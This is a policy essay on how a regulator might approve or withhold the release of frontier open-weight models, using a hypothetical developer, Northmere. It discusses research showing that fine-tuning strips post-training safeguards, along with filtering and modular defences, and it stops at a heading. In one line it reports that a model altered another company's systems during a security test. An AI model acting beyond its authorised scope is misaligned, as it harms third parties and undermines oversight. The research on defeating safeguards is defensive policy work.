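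Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open weights in any of the three, though their summary is too short to rule one out. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, is a better guide. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Northmere's model would qualify, whatever the company did with the weights. But only large developers would have needed an annual independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post gives the threshold as $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. A smaller company could have published a frontier model without an audit. The July bill did let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, even during development. Sexton objects, however, that the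 bill required nobody to decide before each release whether to block it.

Two other efforts are less advanced or less suited to open weights. In September, Senate negotiators, including the majority leader John Thune, were drafting a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that no text was public, so the bill's treatment of open weights was unknown. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. A shutdown order against weights that people have already downloaded would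 run into the same difficulty as California's "full shutdown".

### Whether the test comes too late

Fortune reported that under the August framework, officials asked companies for models as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Test results from these models are more relevant because they are the ones customers will get. But by then it is too late to filter hazardous material out of the training data.

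Refusing to release a model's weights after evaluation still protects the public, but it wastes a model that the developer could perhaps have built differently and published. This is awkward for supporters of deferral, who want harmless models to reach the people who would use them.

The most direct answer to the problem is Sexton's proposal to run evaluations throughout development and continue them after release. If evaluators tested a copy of Northmere's model after 30 of its 100 days of training and found a dangerous ability that came from the data, the company could remove the material and start again, losing a month of computing instead of the whole run. But the evaluators might find nothing, because much of what a model can do appears only in post-training, so a clean result partway through shouldn't count as permission to publish.

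Defenders of deferral can also argue that a developer builds for the test it expects. If Northmere knows in January that evaluators will fine-tune its model on virology in October, it has a strong reason to leave virology out. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio into training methods that may make open weights safer, and a developer would have more reason to use them if they helped its model pass a later test. This incentive works only if developers know the standard well in advance. The American framework is secret, and Fortune found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. The thresholds that Özcan and colleagues propose would be much more useful, provided that the safety institutes published them before training began. A developer that misjudged the test's requirements could still have to pay for a second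 training run.

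## The case for declaring a plan before training and confirming it after evaluation

Supporters of two-stage approval want to spare developers a second training run. A reviewer would read Northmere's data plan in January, when the company can still change it without retraining the model, and decide on release in October, after seeing the test results.

In the January declaration, Northmere would state that it wants to release the model as a public download in December, what the model is for, and what material it will leave out of the training data. It could also forecast how much more dangerous the model would be with its safeguards removed than with them intact, which Tse and colleagues recommend doing before development. They cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. A developer planning a large open model should therefore rely less on the refusals it teaches in post-training.

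If the body requires filtering, it can also ask for a record of what Northmere filtered, so that the evaluators can check it. In October they would test the model in the most dangerous form a capable downloader could give it and compare it with what is already available. Tse and colleagues sort the results into three zones. A model is released with open weights if even modified copies pose an acceptable risk, gets a restricted or staged release if the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, and stays unreleased if it crosses a red line. They would also repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the post-training or the form of release.

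Northmere could make its plan more cautious at any time, for instance by selling access instead of offering a download. The body could narrow the plan too, perhaps to a download for vetted researchers. A developer moving from closed to open would have to meet the conditions that an open applicant accepted in January. Without this rule, any developer could avoid those conditions by declaring a closed model and changing its mind later.

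### Keeping dangerous biology out of the training data

The main argument for asking about open-weight release before training is that developers must filter training data before pre-training, when models acquire most of their core knowledge, according to evidence cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Developers can try to make a finished model forget something (called unlearning), but people who have the weights can usually restore that knowledge quickly with further training.

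In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned the material would resist better. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), one on all the data and the others on filtered versions. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

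The researchers tested the models on a public set of biology questions. The questions are fairly harmless, but they indicate whether a model has the kind of knowledge that could help with a biological weapon. Always choosing the longest answer was enough to score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

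The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards that earlier work had added after pre-training consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text also didn't make the filtered models more capable on biological threats, but it quickly undid the best of the safeguards added after pre-training. This matters for users such as a hospital that adapts a model to its own records and doesn't want to weaken its safeguards.

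O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and somebody who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be scarcer, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering would seriously hinder an amateur but only slightly hinder a government laboratory.

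Filtering did not stop models from answering questions well when the prompt included the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the right paper can also read it without a model, so the added risk may be small. This argument is less reassuring for a frontier model, which might do much more with a paper than answer a multiple-choice question about it.

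Developers can also actively suppress dangerous knowledge while training a model on filtered data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this using medical knowledge as a stand-in. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Suppression, like filtering, has to happen during pre-training, which supports an early review.

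All these models are small; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, warns that a capable model might use general reasoning to work out what the filter removed. The company still thinks filtering is promising for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents.

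Leaving material out of the training data is much less promising for the danger in Northmere's bad October finding. The company is building a software engineering model, and the model may learn to break into networks from the same code that makes it useful. Northmere can omit virology with little loss, but removing everything that might help an intruder could ruin the model. Tse and colleagues add that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. The argument for a January review is therefore considerably stronger for biological misuse than for cyberattacks.

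### Models with removable parts

The research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei mentioned involves training a model on sensitive material but keeping the resulting knowledge in removable parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes adding a small module for each sensitive subject to each layer of a neural network. When the training text is about virology, the algorithm always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared network only some of the time. On ordinary text, it adjusts the shared network, occasionally with a random module switched on, so that the network learns to work with or without it. Removing the virology module after training should then remove most of what the model learned about virology specifically.

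The experiments used models with 800 million parameters and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. After a subject's module was removed, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and nearly as well as an ordinary model on everything else. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. Fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method tested for comparison, but restored much less of the knowledge removed with the modules.

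Real training data are badly labelled, so the researchers repeated the experiment with labels on only half the text. The filtered models now did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent of its training. The figure for the modular model was 60 per cent, which is still high, probably because much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is how to read scientific English. Removal worked better as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

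Nobody knows whether the trend continues at the frontier. Roland and colleagues did not test how post-training affects the separation, and their fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They also expect difficulty where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, as it does in Northmere's case.

If the method scales, it would give the body a better choice in October. Northmere could keep the virology module on its own servers for vaccine researchers it had vetted, and publish the rest of the model. But it would have to build in the modules before training, which again favours an early review. The modular models took about as much computing power to train as an ordinary one, so the body could require modules from every applicant, and Northmere might not have to say in January whether it wanted an open release.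 Filtering is harder to require of everyone, because a company with a well-monitored closed model may have good reasons to let it learn virology. Roland and colleagues expect, though, that building modules into a commercial system would take significant effort.

A result from October 2026 challenges the central argument more directly. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them at a time. The method adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them and removes them before public release. It removed the knowledge as well as the strongest of nine unlearning methods did, and it was the only method whose removal survived later fine-tuning. It also appears to work on a model that has already learned the material. If it holds up on frontier models, a reviewer who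 waits until after training to consider release will lose much less than supporters of two-stage approval believe. For a body designing its rules today, filtering the training data is still safer because several groups have tested it.

### How close European law comes

The European Union already requires an early notice and a late assessment, but developers do not apply for permission at either point. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to the law firm Steptoe. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will meet the threshold, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm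 Mishcon de Reya. Northmere would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations about a week into its run, but it would have known this when it settled the training plan, so its notice could fall due before the run began.

The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, but Article 52 does not require the developer to say whether it intends to publish the weights. The deadline is the same for open and closed models. A European regulator could therefore learn in January that Northmere was training a very large model, but not that anyone would be able to download it in December.

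The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets out the later duties. A company that signs it must finalize its safety framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before launch. The company must run lighter tests during development and a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must explain why in a report to the EU's AI Office. CSET judged that these standards went far beyond what the industry was doing.

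The weakness for open weights is that the report is due only by launch. The AI Office can even let a company acting in good faith send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. If the Office then finds a mistake in the assessment, the company can restrict access to a closed model, but people may have been downloading an open model's weights for three weeks.

The code does give companies reason to consider open release earlier than that, because their safeguards must suit the way they plan to distribute the model and be robust to attacks such as fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues note that for open weights the code emphasizes safeguards before release. Companies must protect the weights from theft until they publish or delete them, unless a better model is already available for download. A sensible company would therefore decide how to release a model before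 choosing the training data, but the code does not require it to declare that decision before training. Any future plans it shares with the AI Office are treated as "subject to change". To create a two-stage approval process, the EU would have to require companies to include the release plan in the early notice and get the Office's confirmation before publishing the weights.

### One licence or several

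A body with the power to refuse would also have to decide how many permissions to require. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Smith (2024) describes several options. A regulator could grant a single licence before development, with conditions that apply throughout training and deployment. It could issue separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the deployment. Or it could require a licence only for deployment and refuse it to a developer that had trained the model unsafely.

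A single licence suits a closed model, because revoking it still has an effect after launch. For an open model, the licensing body would have to decide on release before training or write a second decision into the licence, which would effectively make it two licences. Separate licences for training and deployment come close to two-stage approval, as long as the training licence application includes the release plan.

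A deployment licence with conditions on training is a serious alternative to declaring a plan. The body could announce that it will never approve an open release of a model trained on detailed virology, and no official would need to read Northmere's plan in January. But as with deferral, a developer that misjudged the standard would find out only after training. Research on filtering is moving quickly and there is no agreed standard, so for now reviewing the plan early is probably worth the effort. The review can also cover security, since Smith warns that a regulator looking only at deployment could miss the risk of theft.

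### When a plan becomes an expectation

The January approval could make an October refusal harder. Northmere may have told its customers they will be able to download the model, and it will have filtered its data as the body instructed. If the body then refuses because of the model's hacking ability, the company can complain that it did everything the reviewers asked. The reviewers would also have to turn down a plan they had approved nine months earlier.

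Developers already talk about releases in this way. When Thinking Machines published its Inkling model in July 2026, it was still testing a smaller version, Inkling-Small. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) recorded the company's promise to release those weights "once that work is complete". The promise allowed for delays in testing but did not say what would happen if the model failed. The company published the weights after running its own tests, bringing in four outside organisations, and checking copies that it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

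The promise therefore did no visible harm, but because the result was clean, we don't know how the company would have handled a bad one. Thinking Machines has since written that its stages of access do not automatically end with publishing the weights. It plans to publish the conditions that would stop a release, but had not done so when it set out the policy.

An approving body could insist on those conditions in January. The permission would treat the declared plan as an upper limit and list the test results that would lead to refusal. The body could also forbid Northmere to announce a release date before confirmation, and assign the October review to different staff. These rules would reduce the pressure but not remove it, because customers and investors can guess that a company with an approved plan for open release hopes to carry it out.

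### What a second review costs

Two reviews take more work than one, and a small company has fewer people to do it. Smith warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, whose company is one of those firms, told an interviewer he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks.

Filtering is a small part of the cost. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 chips. Waiting could cost far more. If Northmere's $1.25 billion worth of chips lose their value evenly over five years, each idle week before the January decision costs about $4.8 million. Northmere can avoid most of that by applying while the data centre is still being built. A smaller developer that has rented chips for a fixed period may not be able to do this, so the body would need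 a firm deadline for its first answer.

Under the European code, small and medium-sized companies can submit less detailed reports, and no signatory has to repeat an assessment that is still valid. Lighter paperwork is reasonable, but it would be a mistake for the body to base lighter testing on company size, because a dangerous model does as much harm when a small firm publishes it.

Tse and colleagues instead match the evaluation effort to the model's abilities. A release that surpasses the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation. If a small developer's model turned out in October to be well behind the frontier, its second review could be short, and its first would have consisted mainly of explaining its data plan.

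## The case against binding commitments to withhold weights, and the claim of discrimination

A commitment to withhold weights is worst for developers whose business depends on publishing them, and for everyone who would have downloaded them. The most widely supported statement of their case is an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). When it was published, Kimi K3 had just approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reported that the letter first appeared on Nvidia's website, backed by Microsoft, IBM, Meta and more than a dozen other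 firms. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies that had signed it by 2 August.

The signatories included long-standing defenders of open development, such as Hugging Face, Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, and companies with a more obvious stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run their own models, and Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models on their servers. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI and Google signed some days late, after their absence had become a news story, according to the technology blog Techdirt (2026).

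The signatories argued against a ban and did not discuss training approval. But they want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and object to assuming that closed systems are safer by default. A developer that commits at training approval to withholding weights makes that assumption before a model exists that could have demonstrated harm.

### What people would lose

When a model's weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to it. Competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. The developer of a closed model decides who can sell access to it. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as dominant suppliers that also build and invest in applications,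 and so compete with the startups that depend on them. Those startups could use an open model instead of relying on a competitor's.

Open weights do not guarantee competition, though. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, Research*, part of the agency's 2024 report, notes that a large company can use a free release to push out competitors and get outsiders to improve its systems for nothing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay strongly in favour of open weights, concedes that only a few rich firms may be able to afford frontier training, and that those firms may later stop sharing the results.

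Customers also want control over their data and the model. The AI Frontiers essay calls a closed provider's assurances of privacy and access "parchment guarantees", because the customer has to take them on trust. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Customers of closed models can also lose access through no fault of their own, as in June 2026, when US export controls ended public access to Anthropic's Fable 5. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* reported that such restrictions were increasing businesses' interest in open alternatives, including Chinese ones.

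If weights were withheld, outside researchers could not run some kinds of test. Hugging Face (2024) pointed out in its comment to the NTIA's inquiry that measuring a model's energy use requires running it on hardware the tester controls. Tests of what a model has memorised often need internal data that hosted services don't consistently provide. Unannounced changes to a hosted model also make test results unreliable. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), a set of recommendations for the European Union, rejects the idea that "secret is safer" and warns that closed systems hide mistakes and hinder regulators.

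These are strong reasons to give outsiders the weights, but weaker reasons to give them to everybody. Hugging Face itself suggested that an independent organisation could grant access for specific research projects, which would reach a broad range of people without a public download. A commitment to withhold weights could include an exception for this. The organisation might still turn down researchers who would have found problems that everyone else missed.

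On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that closed models can be breached or go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, replies that it is bad for attackers and defenders to have the same model, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. He wants defenders to get a better model first. Northmere could arrange that under a withholding commitment by giving selected defenders early access, but a small hospital or a foreign water company may not be selected.

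The letter's signatories call the risks of open weights "real and distinct", and admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that a prohibition is the wrong response.

### Who says "discrimination"

Opponents of restrictions on open weights rarely call them discriminatory. Most call them "chilling", "burdensome" or "disproportionate", and they are usually talking about licensing, liability or export controls rather than a promise made before training.

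California's SB 1047 drew the angriest language. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng called the bill an "attack" on open source. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), from the research company Answer.AI, called the bill's requirements "overly burdensome" and warned that they could discourage open-source development. Researchers from the University of California and elsewhere, quoted in the magazine Reason, said the bill would "chill" open releases and harm their work. *Block SB 1047*, from From the New World, came closest to alleging unequal treatment, citing "asymmetric burdens on open source".

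Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* does say that the bill "discriminates", but "against AI startup developers". The industry group objected that the bill held developers of original frontier models to stricter standards than those who adapt existing models, which it says large companies prefer to do. That objection concerns the size of the company more than the openness of its models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also noted that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, which makes "startup" a strange description of the developers affected.

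Other organisations used similar language. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) warned that the EU's AI Act "risks chilling open source AI development". Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology organised a joint letter to the US Commerce Secretary, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), which EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative also signed. It warned that an export licensing regime "could disproportionately harm small firms".

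Hugging Face came closer to a principle of equal treatment, asking that general conditions treat "broadly commercialized and broadly shared" models similarly. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the NTIA's inquiry to be wary of calls to treat open models differently from closed ones, according to Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

These complaints can reasonably be called "discrimination," but the term covers three claims, and one can be true even if the others are false. The first is that a rule aimed at open weights treats similar models differently. The second is that even a neutral rule can be impossible for open developers to follow. The third is that withholding weights benefits closed companies and the countries they are based in.

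### A rule aimed at open weights

Suppose a rule bars anyone from publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule applies to every developer, but Anthropic would not have to change what it does, because it has never released an open-weight model, while Northmere would lose the business it was planning to build.

Whether this is unfair depends on whether the open and closed versions of a model pose different risks. If the October finding is clean, neither version adds to the harm that people can already do, yet Northmere may sell access to the closed version and may not publish the open one. If the finding is bad, the risks differ because Northmere can monitor and block only the customers on its own servers.

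The complaint is therefore justified only for harmless models, but a rule that takes effect in January also covers dangerous ones. A narrower rule avoids much of the problem. The AI Frontiers essay criticises repeated proposals in Congress that would license only "frontier models with low risk" for open-source deployment. Under such a rule, Northmere's model would qualify after a clean evaluation. The company could still complain if the body stopped it from publishing a risky model but let a competitor sell access to one with equally bad results, after evaluators had shown that the competitor's safeguards were easy to bypass.

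Some rules single out open weights to favour them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, describes a US export rule that let developers publish open weights without a licence because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits outweighed the risks at the time. The department moved to rescind the rule in May 2025. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) calls the distinction between open and closed models "somewhat arbitrary", but few supporters of open weights would want to abolish it where it favours them. They would do better to object to rules that treat open and closed models differently without evidence that their risks differ.

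### A neutral rule that open developers cannot follow

Now suppose a rule requires every developer to be able to shut down all copies of its model within a day. The rule would effectively ban open release, even though it does not mention open weights. A closed developer could comply, but Northmere could not once it had published the weights, however much it spent.

A duty to monitor users or to guarantee that nobody will misuse the model would have the same effect. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* said of SB 1047 that developers could not give the necessary assurances "without restricting access to models altogether". The AI Frontiers essay adds that legislators and courts have little basis for deciding what counts as reasonable care, so they tend to look to the practices of closed companies.

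This is the strongest version of the discrimination claim, and California's legislators largely accepted it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told reporters that he had made several changes to the bill in response to concerns about open models, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). He had limited the shutdown duty and made clear that developers would not be responsible for an open model if somebody altered it so much that it was effectively a different one.

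The changes made the burden fairer but left the public less protected from open models than from closed ones. The developer of a closed model that turned out to be dangerous would have to shut it down, while the developer of an open one would have to shut down only one copy out of perhaps thousands. The legislature could not write a shutdown rule that both kinds of developer were able to follow and that also protected the public equally from both kinds of model.

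An approving body could avoid some of this by specifying a result instead of a method. It might require that no model, in the form people receive it, make a biological attack more likely, and let developers decide how to achieve that. A closed developer could rely on monitoring and an open one on filtered training data. Northmere might pass that test. It would probably fail a similar test for network intrusion, since filtering helps little there. But it would fail because of what its model could do, not because someone wrote the rule with closed companies in mind.

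Lawmakers can also place duties on those able to carry them out, such as the websites that host model weights. From 1 January 2027, a California law will forbid websites that offer weights for download from knowingly hosting generative AI systems that do not add the required disclosures, according to The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*. Hugging Face, which runs the largest such site, says that platforms can drastically reduce a risky model's availability by attaching warnings, limiting who downloads it or removing it. These measures would deter casual users, but they would not recover copies already downloaded by people who want to misuse the model.

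Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* distinguishes the complaint that small developers cannot afford more oversight from the complaint about releasing weights. Small closed companies face the same compliance costs, and Meta, Amazon and Nvidia can pay for lawyers and auditors whether or not they release their weights. If the body is worried about cost, it can offer simpler procedures or financial help, but neither would make it possible to recall a published model.

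### Who depends on whom

A third rule might keep every frontier model on its developer's servers and let the developer decide who can buy access. Since the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, people elsewhere would depend on companies in those two countries and on the governments that regulate them.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the NTIA's inquiry that open models could be an "equalizing force" for places that have historically had less access to knowledge, according to the Open Source Initiative. The digital-rights group Access Now asked the agency to consider corporate power and the effects on marginalised communities, including their links to the Global South. The industry letter of July 2026 barely addresses this. It focuses on American leadership, and no major Chinese developer signed it. But its warning about dependence on a few providers applies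 even more to a health ministry in Kenya than to a bank in New York, because the bank can at least lobby its own government.

This version of the claim is partly right. Under the rule, the ministry could lose its AI system because of a decision in Washington or Beijing, whereas a downloaded model would keep working. But downloads would do less to reduce inequality between countries than they seem to. A country without large data centres would have to rent machines to run one of the largest models, possibly from the same foreign companies it was trying to avoid. Smaller open models, which an approving body would never review, may be more useful to such a country. Poorer countries would also share the danger. If Northmere published a working intrusion tool, criminals could use it against the ministry, which may have fewer people to defend its network than the bank does.

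The international body could make the rule fairer by requiring developers to offer access to customers in all member countries on the same terms. Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a similar condition, which would bar closed providers from "unjust discrimination in pricing, speed, or quality of service" against companies that compete with them. Requiring equal terms would help with high prices and arbitrary refusals. It would not give the ministry a private place to process patient records, and it would protect access only while the developer's government respected the condition.

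### When a difference in risk justifies a different rule

Supporters of restrictions reply that treating open weights differently is fair because they are more dangerous. Their opponents concede part of this. The AI Frontiers essay accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise identical closed one, and that it may be impossible to withdraw. The Mozilla letter says that openness may make some risks worse. Opponents of restrictions dispute how large the difference is and who has to prove it.

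Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, urged the NTIA to consider marginal risk, as the agency later did. Hugging Face set out more specific conditions under which open weights can be riskier than a hosted service. The attack must require a kind of fine-tuning that the service does not offer. The host must also be able to recognise malicious output automatically, and its safeguards must withstand basic attempts to get round them. If the host cannot do those things, keeping the weights private protects less than it seems to.

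Evaluators could test this on Northmere's model. They could give one group of skilled attackers access through the company's servers, with the usual monitoring, and give another group the weights, with the same time and budget for both. If only the group with the weights broke into the test networks, the body would have good evidence for allowing server access but refusing publication. If both groups succeeded equally often, it would have no reason to treat the open version more harshly, although it might want to restrict both.

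The result could well be less one-sided than supporters of withholding expect. A professional hired to test a company's defences and a criminal trying to rob it may ask the model for much the same code, so Northmere could struggle to tell them apart. Biology might be easier to monitor, because fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a virus more dangerous. A single rule for all open weights would not account for this difference.

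The AI Frontiers essay sets a higher standard of proof. It would allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable, cheaper measures cannot reduce it, and the estimates reach a minimum level of confidence. It argued partly that the best models in August 2025 gave malicious people only negligible advantages. That is much harder to defend in late 2026, after Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test. But the essay accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation of frontier models before release and a documented decision that takes account of foreseeable risks. This is close to what Amodei proposed in his reply to the industry letter.

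The experiment with two groups of attackers is possible only in October, so the body could use its result to justify refusing to let Northmere publish this model, but not to justify having made the company promise in January to withhold whatever it produced. Anyone who wants the promise in January has to argue from uncertainty instead, as MIRI does. If evaluations often miss dangerous abilities and publication is permanent, the body has a reason to be stricter with open weights even without evidence against a particular model. To support that argument, it would need to know how often evaluations fail and how much harm follows when they do.

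### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights would also face a constitutional objection. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which requires people to get the government's permission before they publish. The Mozilla letter warned that restrictions on weights "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

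The argument draws on lawsuits over encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled that the program's source code, its human-readable form, was protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. In 2000 another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley*.

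Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases do not extend to weights. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but even an expert cannot learn what a model does by reading its billions of numbers. He thinks weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine, though he allows for exceptions, such as distributing weights to protest regulation. Even where the First Amendment applies, a restriction on distribution can survive. In 2001 a court accepted that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking DVDs but still upheld an order against distributing it.

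Lawyers disagree about how strongly the First Amendment protects language models. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues that they are "pure speech" because they model expressive activity, so restrictions on them should face the most demanding constitutional test. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also on Lawfare, replies that a model's answers are not messages from one human to another, though it does not rule out some protection.

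Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. When the Supreme Court allowed states to license films in 1965, it required censors to decide quickly, to prove that a film was unprotected, and to submit to prompt review by a judge. Similar safeguards would suit a review in October, when the government could show a judge the test results, but would poorly suit a withholding commitment made in January, before there are any results. Making the commitment a condition of training approval might not solve the problem, since American courts sometimes strike down permits that require people to give up a constitutional right.

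The First Amendment would not bind an international body or other countries. But the United States would have to enforce the body's decisions against American companies, and those companies could sue.

### Who profits from the rules

Critics also accuse closed developers of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to protect their own business. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, is among those who say that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. The Heritage Foundation's *California’s Gift to Big Tech* accuses established firms of trying to "weaponize regulation against open-source challengers".

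Techdirt makes a more detailed case against Anthropic. It questions what Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation would add to safety if the safety tests he wants can find dangerous abilities however a model acquired them. It concludes that the purpose is to weaken cheaper competitors. Amodei's own explanation is that distillation helps an authoritarian state catch up with the United States. Techdirt also warns that compulsory testing can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage.

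Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate, but so do its critics. Nvidia sells more chips if people run their own models, and hosting companies need models to host. Since almost everyone stands to gain or lose money, it is more useful to ask what a proposed rule would cost the company that supports it. Axios reported that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and allowed the state to sue companies that broke the rules. The tests would have cost Anthropic money, although it could afford them more easily than a small competitor could. A commitment by all developers to withhold weights would cost Anthropic almost nothing and would remove the competitors that give their models away. Supporting such a commitment would raise the strongest suspicion of regulatory capture, but Anthropic has not asked for one, and Amodei has rejected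 a ban.

American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation and the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that closed companies release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. An approving body could similarly pair any promise to withhold a frontier model with a duty to publish a safer one. Northmere's customers would still get a model they could run themselves, though perhaps not the one they were waiting for.

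## What cannot be undone once weights are published

The claim that publishing weights is irreversible covers four problems. Copies stay in circulation, nobody can monitor how people use them, the developer can no longer repair the safeguards, and any harm that follows may be permanent.

Copies of any popular model will almost certainly survive, because one copy on a disconnected disk is enough to start distributing it again. The developer will almost certainly also be unable to monitor people who run the model on their own machines, though a hosting company can still see what its customers ask. The developer can publish a version with better safeguards, which a hospital would probably install, but a criminal would keep the old one.

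Harm depends on whether the model has a dangerous ability, whether somebody competent uses it, and whether the defences hold. If Northmere's clean finding in October is right, publication leaves permanent but harmless copies. A closed model can also cause permanent harm, since closing a thief's account does not undo the theft of a database.

### Two withdrawals

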